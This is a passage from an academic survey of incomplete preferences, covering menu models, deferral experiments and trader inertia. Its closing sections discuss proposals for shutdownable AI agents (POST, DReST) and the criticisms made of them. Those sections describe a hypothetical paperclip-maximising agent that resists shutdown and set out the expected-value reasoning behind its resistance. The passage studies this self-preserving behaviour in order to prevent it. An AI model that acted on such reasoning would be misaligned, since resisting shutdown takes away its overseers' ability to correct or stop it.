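Kreps's formula does not connect the list of tastes to what the agent later chooses. Alan Kraus and Jacob Sagi point out that an agent might simply like longer menus, whatever is on them. In *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (2002), they derive the value of flexibility from incomplete preferences instead.

In Kraus and Sagi's model, the agent picks a lottery from its current menu at each date. The lottery determines what the agent consumes now and which menu it will face at the next date. Each date has a partial ranking that satisfies transitivity, continuity and independence, so it is a unanimity ranking over a set of utility functions. When the date arrives, the agent chooses by some complete ranking that agrees with the partial one, but it may not know beforehand which one. The agent can also choose by lottery from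 any menu.

Their consistency condition compares two menus for tomorrow, f and g, when consumption today is the same:

Suppose every option in g has a counterpart in f that is at least as good under tomorrow's partial ranking, and that for some undominated option in g, the counterpart is better on every utility function. Then the agent prefers f to g today.

The condition never mentions flexibility, but it makes Kay prefer {A, B} to {A}:

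1. Compare {A} with {A, B−}. The only option in {A} is also in {A, B−}, so the larger menu is at least as good. (This step uses a weaker form of the condition, which follows from continuity.)
2. Compare {A, B−} with {A, B}. B is better than B− on both scores, and B− is undominated because it has a gap with A. Kay therefore prefers {A, B}.
3. By transitivity, she prefers {A, B} to {A}.

The second step depends on the gap between A and B−. If Kay were sure to prefer A to B−, B− would be dominated, and replacing it with B might not improve the menu.

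Kraus and Sagi prove that the value of a menu today depends on the highest expected utility it offers under each of tomorrow's possible utility functions, and that raising any of these maximums raises the menu's value, with a technical exception for the worst menus. The model does not require the agent to average the maximums, and it also covers agents that have a set of probability distributions over their future tastes and judge a menu by its lowest expected value across that set.

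The standard theory of recursive utility, which Kreps and Evan Porteus published in 1978, gives the agent a complete ranking at every date. Consistency means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches the ranking the agent will have tomorrow, so an observer who knows today's ranking can predict the choice. Kraus and Sagi's condition requires only that Kay's choice of menu respect the comparisons she is certain to make tomorrow, and that she not later take something she was willing to give up without getting anything in return. An observer cannot use this condition to predict whether she will take A or B.

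If tomorrow's set contains a single utility function, the paper's condition is equivalent to the one Kreps and Porteus use. If the set at every later date also contains only one, the model reduces to recursive utility, where the value of a choice depends on present consumption and the value of the best continuation.

The model assumes independence, so it does not cover some investors. Kraus and Sagi give the example of one who knows that she will weigh average return against variance, but not how heavily. One investment may be at least as good as another for every weight she might adopt, yet stop being so once both are mixed with the same third investment.

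### Which future tastes count

If Kay has to commit now, the even-chance calculation ranks A above B−, by 7.5 to 6.5, even though she has a gap between them. So a gap may not show in choices between single options, but it does show in choices between menus, because {A, B−} is worth 9.5, more than either option alone.

*Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space* (Koida 2018) makes this connection exact with a condition called dominance consistency. Under this condition, adding an option improves a menu if and only if no option or lottery already available from the menu is at least as good as the new option. Together with standard assumptions, this implies that a single set of utility functions explains both the gaps in the agent's preferences and its taste for flexibility.

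Dominance consistency tests whether the even-chance calculation includes enough tastes. The divided summer, C, scores (7, 7), and a coin toss between A and B scores (7.5, 7.5), so adding C to {A, B} should not change the menu's value. If C instead scored (8, 8), no lottery over A and B would be at least as good on both scores, so adding C should raise the menu's value. But the even-chance calculation would value the menu at 10 with or without C, because C is not the best option under either function.

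The calculation leaves out intermediate tastes. Suppose instead that Kay's taste in June is equally likely to be any weighting of the two scores. {A, B} is then worth 8.75, and adding the improved C raises this to 8.80, because C is best when the weights are nearly equal. This assumption also halves the premium for keeping A and B open, from 2.5 to 1.25.

Sometimes the model should leave out intermediate tastes. Kraus and Sagi describe someone who will be in the mood for either a Shakespeare play or a comic opera, but never close to indifferent between them. Their original condition requires this person to value an improvement to a coin toss between the two, even though they would never choose the toss. To allow for these tastes, Kraus and Sagi count fewer options as undominated, which leaves only the most extreme utility functions. The value of 10 for {A, B} is right if Kay will want only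 time with her children or only painting, but too high if she might want some of each.

### When a larger menu is worse

Someone who expects to remain unable to rank two options may also dislike having to choose between them. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, 2012) models an agent who will still be uncertain about its tastes when it chooses, and who is averse to being undecided then. As Koida describes the model, the value of a menu depends on the lowest, rather than the highest, utility that its undominated options give under each possible taste. If Kay weights her two functions equally, {A, B} is worth only 5, less than either A or B alone.

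*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) distinguishes two forms of this aversion. An agent with intrinsic aversion dislikes any incomparability between options on the menu, while an agent with instrumental aversion dislikes it only when it involves undominated options, since the agent would not choose dominated options anyway.

| Change to the menu | Intrinsic aversion | Instrumental aversion |
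|---|---|---|
| Add B to {A} | Worse | Worse |
| Add A− to {A, B} | Worse | No change |
| Add A to {A−, B} | Worse | Better |

In the last row, intrinsic aversion makes Kay worse off when someone offers her a longer holiday, because that option has a gap with the course. Arlegi and colleagues admit that such results may be counterintuitive, especially on large menus. They think intrinsic aversion fits tasks such as ranking all the candidates for several posts, where gaps between weaker candidates can still matter. For an agent that will take just one option, instrumental aversion is usually the better model.

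Aversion to gaps is different from a wish to avoid temptation. Someone on a diet may prefer a menu with only salad to one with both salad and cake, but prefer the menu with both to one with only cake. An agent averse to gaps would prefer a menu with either option alone to a menu with both.

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent that leaves its options open whenever it is in doubt. They show that, under the usual independence and continuity assumptions, even the slightest indecision forces such an agent to have a preference for flexibility across all menus. It can then never prefer a smaller menu, even to avoid temptation.

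Arlegi and colleagues avoid this result by using Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness. A gap in the agent's preferences is tentative if the agent expects to resolve it before the final choice, and assertive otherwise. A tentative gap between two options makes the menu containing both better than either alone, and an assertive gap makes it worse.

Larger menus can contain both kinds of gap. In the combined model with intrinsic aversion, one assertive gap between a new option and the menu outweighs any number of tentative gaps. Suppose Kay will learn how a hiking trip compares with the holiday, but never how it compares with the course. Adding the trip to {A, B} then makes the menu worse, however much she might learn from comparing the trip with the holiday. The combined model with instrumental aversion is less strict, but it leaves some menus unranked.

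A modeller who can estimate probabilities does not need such a strict rule. If the gap closes with probability r, and {A, B} is worth 10 when it closes and 5 when it does not, the expected value of {A, B} is 5 + 5r. Kay should then keep both options open if the gap is more likely than not to close, and otherwise commit to one.

### Learning one comparison at a time

None of these models describes how an agent comes to rank its options. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, treat learning as the step-by-step extension of a partial ranking. They set aside indifference by keeping one option from each group of equally good ones, and make four assumptions:

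1. The ranking is transitive at every stage, and no two different options are tied.
2. The agent starts with no comparisons at all.
3. It never loses or reverses a preference.
4. It learns exactly one new comparison at each stage, until none remain.

With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the ranking is complete after that many stages. The agent may arrive at any of the n! possible orders.

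The fourth assumption restricts the order in which the agent can learn. Suppose Kay starts with her existing rankings of A, A− and A−−, and of B and B−, so six of the ten pairs are still gaps. If she will eventually rank every holiday above every course, she must first rank A above B−. If she ranked A above B first, transitivity would also put A above B−, and she would make two new comparisons at once, which the assumption rules out. But someone who realises in June that she cares mostly about her children might close all six gaps together.

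Abul Naga and Papi discuss relaxing these assumptions. If the agent can learn several comparisons or none at a stage, it may still have gaps in its preferences at the end. If preferences can reverse, the agent no longer builds steadily on what it already knows.

The model also applies to an agent that chooses only when one option is better than all the others on the menu, and otherwise defers. At the start, the agent defers on every menu with more than one option. Once it can choose from a menu, it never defers on that menu again, and it eventually stops deferring altogether. This follows from assuming that the agent learns something at every stage, so it is not evidence that gaps in real preferences close. The model also gives no value to waiting, so Kay cannot use it to decide whether to pay the deposit.

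### Choosing a model

A modeller can learn a good deal by asking how the agent ranks {A}, {B} and {A, B}:

| The agent's preferences | Likely explanation | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} over both {A} and {B} | It expects the gap to close | Kraus and Sagi |
| Both {A} and {B} over {A, B} | It expects to face the gap and dislikes this | Arlegi and colleagues |
| {A} over {A, B}, and {A, B} over {B} | It expects temptation or regret | A model of self-control or regret |
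| No preference for the larger menu over either | It expects the gap to remain and does not mind | A rule for picking across gaps |

The first pattern could also come from an agent that just likes long menus. Adding A− to {A, B} separates the two explanations, because an agent that values flexibility should give up nothing to add an option it will never prefer to A.

Abul Naga and Papi's model helps a modeller work out the order in which comparisons will appear and when an agent will stop deferring. It can be combined with a menu model, which gives the value of waiting for the next comparison. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to a series of menus for agents whose tastes keep changing, such as someone who decides each year how much to save. It covers both agents whose beliefs about their next taste stay the same and agents whose beliefs depend on their present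 taste.

A designer also has to decide how long the agent should keep expecting a gap to close. Suppose Kay can delay her decision by a month by giving up one point on both scores, and always believes there is an even chance that she will know her taste by then. Waiting is worth 1.25 points to her, more than the point she gives up, so she waits. If the gap is permanent, she will wait again every month, and after six months both options will be six points worse. She can avoid this by lowering her estimate of that chance after each month in which she learns nothing.

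## Modelling people, markets and artificial agents

Kay pays to postpone her decision because she hopes to know later what she prefers. Some people in laboratory experiments also pay to postpone choices, and economists have used this behaviour to look for incomplete preferences in real people.

### People who may decline to choose

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. Someone forced to pick between two options they cannot compare may pick in a way that conflicts with their other choices. If they could decline, the conflict might disappear.

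The options were five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. Each participant went through all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset every time, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who then had to choose from it. One participant in four received the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid a small fee, and winners who changed an earlier choice paid a larger one.

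| | First experiment (2013–14) | Second experiment (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who had to choose | 75 | 53 |
| Participants who could defer | 86 | 68 |
| Fee for having deferred | £1 | £0.50 |
| Fee for changing a choice | £4 | £6 |
| Could try the headsets before the final choice | Yes | No |
| Consistent, among those who had to choose | 55% | 60% |
| Consistent, among those who could defer | 69% | 74% |

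Participants counted as consistent if their choices never formed a cycle, such as choosing one headset over another from one menu and making the opposite choice from the next. Across both experiments, 57% of those who had to choose were consistent, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are combined.

People who defer also make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who choose at random from the same menus. Almost none of the simulated choosers were consistent when they had to choose every time, but about 10% were consistent when they faced only the menus on which the real participants had chosen. Subtracting these rates from the participants' rates leaves 57% and 61%, so most of the difference disappears.

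The difference between having to choose and being able to defer was larger for indecisive people. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. Among the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. The people who deferred tended to be more indecisive, so part of this pattern may also be due to their making fewer choices.

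### What deferral can show

About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of their menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared two models of these people's behaviour. In the standard model, a person has complete preferences and always chooses. In the other, a person has incomplete preferences and chooses only when one option is at least as good as everything else on the menu. The second model fitted better for 81% of the people who deferred, and perfectly for 30%. One participant preferred each of two headsets to two others, but deferred when offered just the two favourites and again when offered all four.

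The comparison sets a low bar, because the standard model counts every deferral as an error. Deferral could also have causes other than gaps:

- **Information.** In the first experiment, people who deferred could try the headsets before choosing. But the rate of deferral was similar in the second, where they learned nothing new.
- **Too many options.** People were no more likely to defer on long menus than on short ones.
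- **Avoiding effort.** In the second experiment, a deferral cost £0.50 only if the computer drew that menu and the participant won a headset. The expected cost was therefore about half a penny, so even a slight wish to skip a hard question could explain it.
- **Confusion.** The first experiment included menus with a single headset, and 58 people deferred on at least one of them. The analysis leaves these people out, but their deferrals cannot have come from comparing headsets.

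Deferral fits best with a preference gap that the person hopes to close, or with an aversion to choosing. Indifference alone does not explain it, since someone who likes two headsets equally can take either and avoid the fee. Without an aversion to choosing, a permanent gap explains it poorly too, because paying to wait is then a dominated plan, as with Kay's deposit.

Someone with incomplete preferences who picks any maximal option never needs to defer, so the absence of deferral does not show that preferences are complete. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that their data cannot properly test models in which people choose this way, and that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

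Forced choices can also distort what a machine learns from them. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A person who finds two answers incomparable but has to pick one may pick differently the next time. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that such a person will look irrational in the training data, although nothing is wrong with their preferences. Letting people say that they cannot compare the answers would avoid this, though the headset experiments suggest that some would use the option just to save effort.

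### People who may choose several options

A researcher can also let people select more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people menus made up from six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. They could select as many pairs as they liked from each of 50 menus. The computer then drew one menu for each person:

- A person who had selected everything on it received one pair at random.
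- Anyone else made a final choice from the menu. They kept their full cash payment if they took a pair they had selected before, and lost some of it if they took a different one.

Someone with complete preferences therefore has no reason to select everything unless they like all the options equally. For 100 of the 138 people, removing at most 15 of their 50 choices made the rest consistent with maximising a utility function. This is a generous standard, but none of 10,000 simulated random choosers met it. Among the 100, 83% were indifferent between at least two of the gift-card pairs.

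This design separates indifference from strict preference, but not from a gap. Suppose Kay selects every maximal option. She then selects both options from {A, B}, both from {A−, B}, and only A from {A, A−}. No complete and transitive ranking fits this pattern, which is the one from the small-improvement test, so Gerasimou's method would count one of the selections as a mistake. Some apparent mistakes in such data could therefore come from gaps, and a researcher could check by looking for this pattern.

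Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which people chose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or let a random device decide. Half of them used the device more than once, which models of complete preferences under ambiguity cannot explain in this series of choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues then describe a later experiment, in which about half of the repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for the device, as one would expect if their preferences were incomplete. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they liked randomising for its own sake.

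Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people commit immediately to either a lottery or a sum of money, or decide between them a week later. People who waited accepted slightly worse options to keep both open. As with the deposit for Kay's summer, choosing to wait suggests a gap in a person's preferences that they expect to close, and the test would miss a gap they expect to last.

### Traders who stay put

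In markets, not trading is often a natural default. Bewley uses this default to predict what an agent with a set of probabilities will do. His inertia assumption is that the agent leaves the status quo only for something better under every probability in the set.

Suppose a trader thinks the probability of an event is between 0.4 and 0.6, and values money linearly. A unit bet pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the probability is p, buying the bet at price m is worth p − m, and selling it is worth m − p.

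| Price | Buying | Selling | What the trader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Gains under every p | Loses under every p | Buys |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Gains under some p, loses under others | Gains under some p, loses under others | Nothing |
| Above 0.6 | Loses under every p | Gains under every p | Sells |

A trader with an exact probability of 0.5 would buy at any price below 0.5 and sell at any price above it. Bewley's trader does nothing over a range of prices, so a small change in the price may not lead to a trade.

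Inertia also reduces trade between people who disagree. In Bewley's model, two traders can agree on a price only if their probability ranges don't overlap. Suppose the first trader's range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the second's is 0.5 to 0.7. The first sells only above 0.6 and the second buys only below 0.5, so they can't trade. If they held exact probabilities at the midpoints, 0.5 and 0.6, both would expect to gain from a trade at 0.55. If the second trader's range were instead 0.65 to 0.8, they could trade at any price between 0.6 and 0.65.

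At a price of 0.5, maximality allows the trader to buy, sell or do nothing. Under inertia, the trader does nothing, so two traders with exactly the same beliefs will hold different things if one starts with cash and the other with the bet. An observer who does not know what each of them started with might wrongly conclude that their beliefs differ.

Someone with this trader's beliefs would pay at most 0.4 for the bet but want at least 0.6 to give it up. People's buying and selling prices often differ in this way. Qiu (2016), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, explains the difference with a set of utility functions and a cautious way of combining them. The person worries when buying that the good may be worth less than it seems, and when selling that it may be worth more. Qiu notes that this is consistent with Bewley's inertia.

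Suppose a good is worth €100 on one utility function and €200 on another, and the person gives both equal weight. The buying and selling prices then depend on how cautious the person is:

| Attitude to the gap | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Not cautious: shortfalls and surpluses count equally | €150 | €150 |
| Moderately cautious: shortfalls count double | €133 | €167 |
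| Extremely cautious: only the worst case counts | €100 | €200 |

Without caution, the price difference disappears even though the two utility functions still rank some options differently, so the size of the difference does not measure how incomplete the preferences are.

Qiu also let people divide a probability between €20 in a month and a payment now. The median participant put all of it on the later payment when the immediate one was €15 or less, 65% when it was €18, 45% when it was €19, and none when it was €20. This gradual change fits a person with gaps in their preferences better than one who switches at a single amount. But Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, who found similar randomising, point out that someone with complete preferences that violate independence could also randomise this way.

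### Options that arrive in a list

Mu's *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (2021) applies a similar inertia to options that arrive one after another. The agent starts with the first option on a list, compares it with the next, and switches only if the next one is better. If the two are incomparable, it keeps the one it has.

With this procedure, Kay's choice depends on the order of the list:

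| Order of the list | What Kay ends up with |
|---|---|
| A−, B, A | A |
| B, A−, A | B |
| A, B, A− | A |
| B−, A, B | B |

If the agent's preferences are transitive, it always ends up with a maximal option, so it never regrets passing anything over. Suppose it passed over an option Z earlier in the list and now holds something better than what it held then. If Z were better than its current option, Z would also have been better than the option it held earlier, and the agent would have switched to Z.

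The status quo rule can do worse in a decision tree than in a list. If Kay can reach A in a tree only by first accepting B, the rule leaves her with A−. In a list, she can compare A directly with whatever she holds, without an intermediate swap. A modeller therefore has to know whether options arrive in sequence or whether an agent must take one to reach another.

Mu characterises every pattern of choice that this procedure can produce, and every preference relation that could explain a given set of choices. Short lists show why more than one relation may fit. Suppose an observer sees an agent go through a list of two options, X and then Y:

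- If it ends up with Y, it prefers Y to X.
- If it ends up with X, it does not prefer Y to X, but it may prefer X or be unable to compare them.
- If it also ends up with Y when the order is reversed, it has no strict preference either way.

In the last case, the observer can apply the small-improvement test by repeating both lists with a slightly improved X.

An agent's choice from a longer list leaves more of its preferences undetermined. Suppose an agent with transitive preferences chooses the last option from the list X, Y, Z. It must prefer Z to X, because it either switched from X to Z directly or went from X to Y and then to Z. But it may or may not prefer Z to Y. When Kay chooses A from the list A−, B, A, an observer can conclude that she prefers A to A−, but not that she prefers A to B.

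An observer who does not know the order learns even less. If Kay chooses B when A and B are both available, she may prefer B, or B may just have come first.

### An agent without preferences about when it stops

Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that inertia has a drawback, because some decisions have no obvious status quo. He instead defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference between them if it would choose at random.

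Thornley wants to design artificial agents that don't resist shutdown. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible "life" of an agent, and its length is the number of steps the agent takes before shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

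If the agent were merely indifferent between a short and a long trajectory, a slight improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and a slight improvement to the short one a reason to seek it. A gap prevents this. Unlike Kay's gaps, this one must persist however much either trajectory is improved or worsened, so that a POST-agent never prefers one trajectory to another of a different length.

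POST does not by itself stop the agent from resisting. If it treated the decision as a choice between a short and a long trajectory, it would resist some of the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so both options give some probability to each length. In his example, a badly trained agent cares only about making paperclips:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Chance of later shutdown | Paperclips if shut down later |
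|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 |

Resisting shutdown makes a longer life much more likely, but for each length of life it yields one fewer paperclip than allowing shutdown. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists, since resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2.

Thornley derives the conclusion that a POST-agent allows shutdown in these steps:

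1. POST and three further conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give a positive probability to the same lengths.
2. If an agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it disprefers paying to shift probability from one to another. Thornley calls this condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts.
3. Together, these imply Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent always takes it. The paperclip agent therefore allows shutdown when it has only these two options.
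4. With more options, the agent never takes one that it disprefers to another, and chooses at random among the rest. Thornley calls this Maximality, although the maximality rule used so far does not require random choice.
5. In almost every situation, resisting shutdown is costly. For each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good given each length and better given one. The agent therefore never resists in such a situation.

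### Which conditions carry the weight

The argument depends mainly on the condition against costly shifts. Thornley illustrates it with an ice-cream shop that picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you will not bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. He also expects training to discourage such payments. If a user does not care which of two identical cups of coffee an agent brings, the agent does its job badly if it spends the user's money to influence which one.

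These examples are persuasive when the options are equally good, but not when there is a gap between them. Suppose Kay has a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, for expected scores of (9.5, 5.5). She can reverse the odds if she accepts A− in place of A and B− in place of B, for expected scores of (4.5, 8.5). She has a gap between these gambles, so she may accept the worse versions to change the odds. Any agent with a unanimity ranking may do the same when the loss is small enough, because at least one of its utility functions favours the option that becomes more likely. A designer therefore cannot make an agent neutral just by giving it a set of utility functions.

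Neutrality also limits independence. Thornley extends Neutrality to a condition called Neutrality+, under which the agent compares options by adding up their utilities given each length and ignores how likely each length is. This lets the agent make long-term investments. Suppose one action earns the user $1 immediately, and another earns nothing at first but $3 if the agent is still running at the next step. The first action earns $1 at either length, while the second earns $0 at the shorter length and $3 at the longer one. If the agent values each dollar equally, the sums are 2 and 3, so it chooses the second action.

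An agent that ignores how likely each trajectory length is treats a 90% chance of a short trajectory and a 10% chance of a long one as no better or worse than the reverse odds. Full independence would then allow us to cancel what the two gambles share and conclude that the agent is indifferent between the short and the long trajectory, which POST rules out. Thornley's own independence condition applies only when the two lotteries being compared have the same probabilities over lengths.

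The cost condition can also fail. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that is the best place for one. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

The case is harder when surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make 10 paperclips, instead of 2, if it resists and is shut down later. Neutrality then doesn't settle whether to resist, because resisting is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes later. If utility is the total number of paperclips, Neutrality+ favours resisting, by 10 to 4. Thornley answers that surviving a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to put very little effort into resisting. In his example, such an attempt raises its chance of avoiding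 early shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects these cases to become less important as agents get better at estimating their own power and how people will respond.

Neutrality+ ranks every pair of options that involve the same lengths, and Thornley argues that competent agents choose only between such options. He therefore describes POST-agents' preferences as complete in deployment. The gaps in their preferences matter for training but do not lead to random choices in deployment. This effect is different from trammelling. If money pumps did arise, Thornley would train the agent to choose resolutely, whether or not philosophers consider this rational.

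### Training agents to choose at random

Standard training often produces an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation, which on Thornley's definition counts as having complete preferences. His reward scheme, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), gives an agent a lower reward if it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent cannot observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it cannot learn to alternate between them, and the best it can do is choose at random.

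Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried the method on simple agents that move around a grid. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the set-up that later work uses. The agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays shutdown. Two measures describe its behaviour:

> Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)
>
> Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins given length l ÷ the most coins any policy can expect given length l)

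Here P(l) is the probability that a run has length l, and each sum covers all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half of the time has a neutrality of 1, and one that picks the same length 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Usefulness is 1 when the agent collects as many coins as possible for each length it picks. Thornley and colleagues report that their agents learned to be useful and neutral. Thorstad describes the later gridworld results as close to the best possible on both measures.

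Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The forum version of their paper describes a test, unlike the training tasks, in which four models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Models trained with DReST chose to influence shutdown less often than models trained on a conventional reward. The difference was between 5 and 20 percentage points on this test, and between 17 and 27 on a second one that offered little expected gain for doing so.

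These results are encouraging, and they cover situations that were not in the models' training. But Neutrality requires an agent never to give anything up for such influence, so a lower share does not yet amount to the behaviour that Thornley's argument assumes. The tests also do not show whether an agent has the other properties in the derivation, such as an aversion to costly shifts when the stakes are high.

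### The price of neutrality

Thorstad's main criticism is that neutral agents give up the benefits of running for longer. Suppose the best short run on a grid collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 100. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average and gets a perfect score for usefulness, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run could always offer more coins.

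Deployed agents would usually choose between lotteries over lengths rather than between definite lengths, and the loss can then be even larger. Suppose pressing the button costs one coin and raises the chance of the long run from 1% to 99%. Pressing it yields about 98 coins on average, and not pressing it yields about 2. But at each length, pressing leaves the agent with one coin fewer, so a neutral agent does not press.

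Thorstad compares this with a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay, so you should not pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which someone pays for protection against a smashed windscreen. He replies that this person prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

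This answers the charge of bad reasoning but not the complaint about performance, because the user may well prefer 98 coins to 2 even if the agent has no preference. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, which the expected number of coins captures better. The loss matters less if the user can decide to keep the agent running, and more if the agent has to keep itself running to finish its work.

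Whether Thornley's proposal is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad doubts that current arguments show such resistance to be a serious problem in the cases that matter most, where carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose training has failed to make them care reliably about those wishes. The two therefore disagree mainly about how likely that failure is and how bad it would be.

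Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution, in which an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over every other task, so no amount of success at those tasks can make up for evading it. This gives up continuity but does not require the agent to lack preferences about how long it runs. However, the agent has to learn what counts as evading an instruction, and Thornley argues that this is hard to train because it depends on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as evasion, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not.

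### What the preference relation leaves open

The models of shoppers, traders and machines make different predictions even when the gaps in preference are the same, so a modeller has to specify more than a preference relation. In the case of Bewley's trader, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the predictions can depend heavily on what else the modeller specifies.

| What to specify | Situation | How the prediction changes |
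|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | The trader can buy the bet at 0.5 | An agent with inertia does nothing, one that picks at random sometimes buys, and one that defers waits |
| Planning method | The trader can buy a bet on the event at 0.45, then a bet against it at 0.45 | An agent with inertia that takes one offer at a time refuses both. One that compares whole plans buys both and gains 0.10 for certain |
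| Memory | The trader has bought the bet at 0.55 and can now sell it at 0.45 | An agent that forgets what it paid may sell and lose 0.10. One that remembers can refuse |
| Status quo | The price is 0.5, and the trader starts with either cash or the bet | With inertia, the trader keeps whichever it started with |

Some of these choices depend on each other. Inertia requires a status quo, and the modeller has to say whether the status quo changes after each trade or stays fixed at what the agent held at the start. If it stays fixed, the agent has to remember its original position, because it judges each new offer by what accepting the offer would add to that position. Random choice needs no status quo, but the modeller has to say whether the agent picks again at every node or picks one plan at random and keeps to it. Memory can also have different effects in training and in use. Training with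 DReST works only if the agent cannot remember the lengths it chose before, but an agent that keeps to a plan in use has to remember the plan.

For people, the modeller usually has to infer these features from the same choices that are supposed to reveal the preferences. A trader who does nothing at a price of 0.5 may have inertia, may be following a cautious rule or may have picked not trading at random. Changing what the trader starts with helps to distinguish these explanations. A trader with inertia who starts with the bet will keep it, while one who picks at random will sometimes sell it. The designer of an artificial agent can set the features directly but still has to test whether training has produced them.
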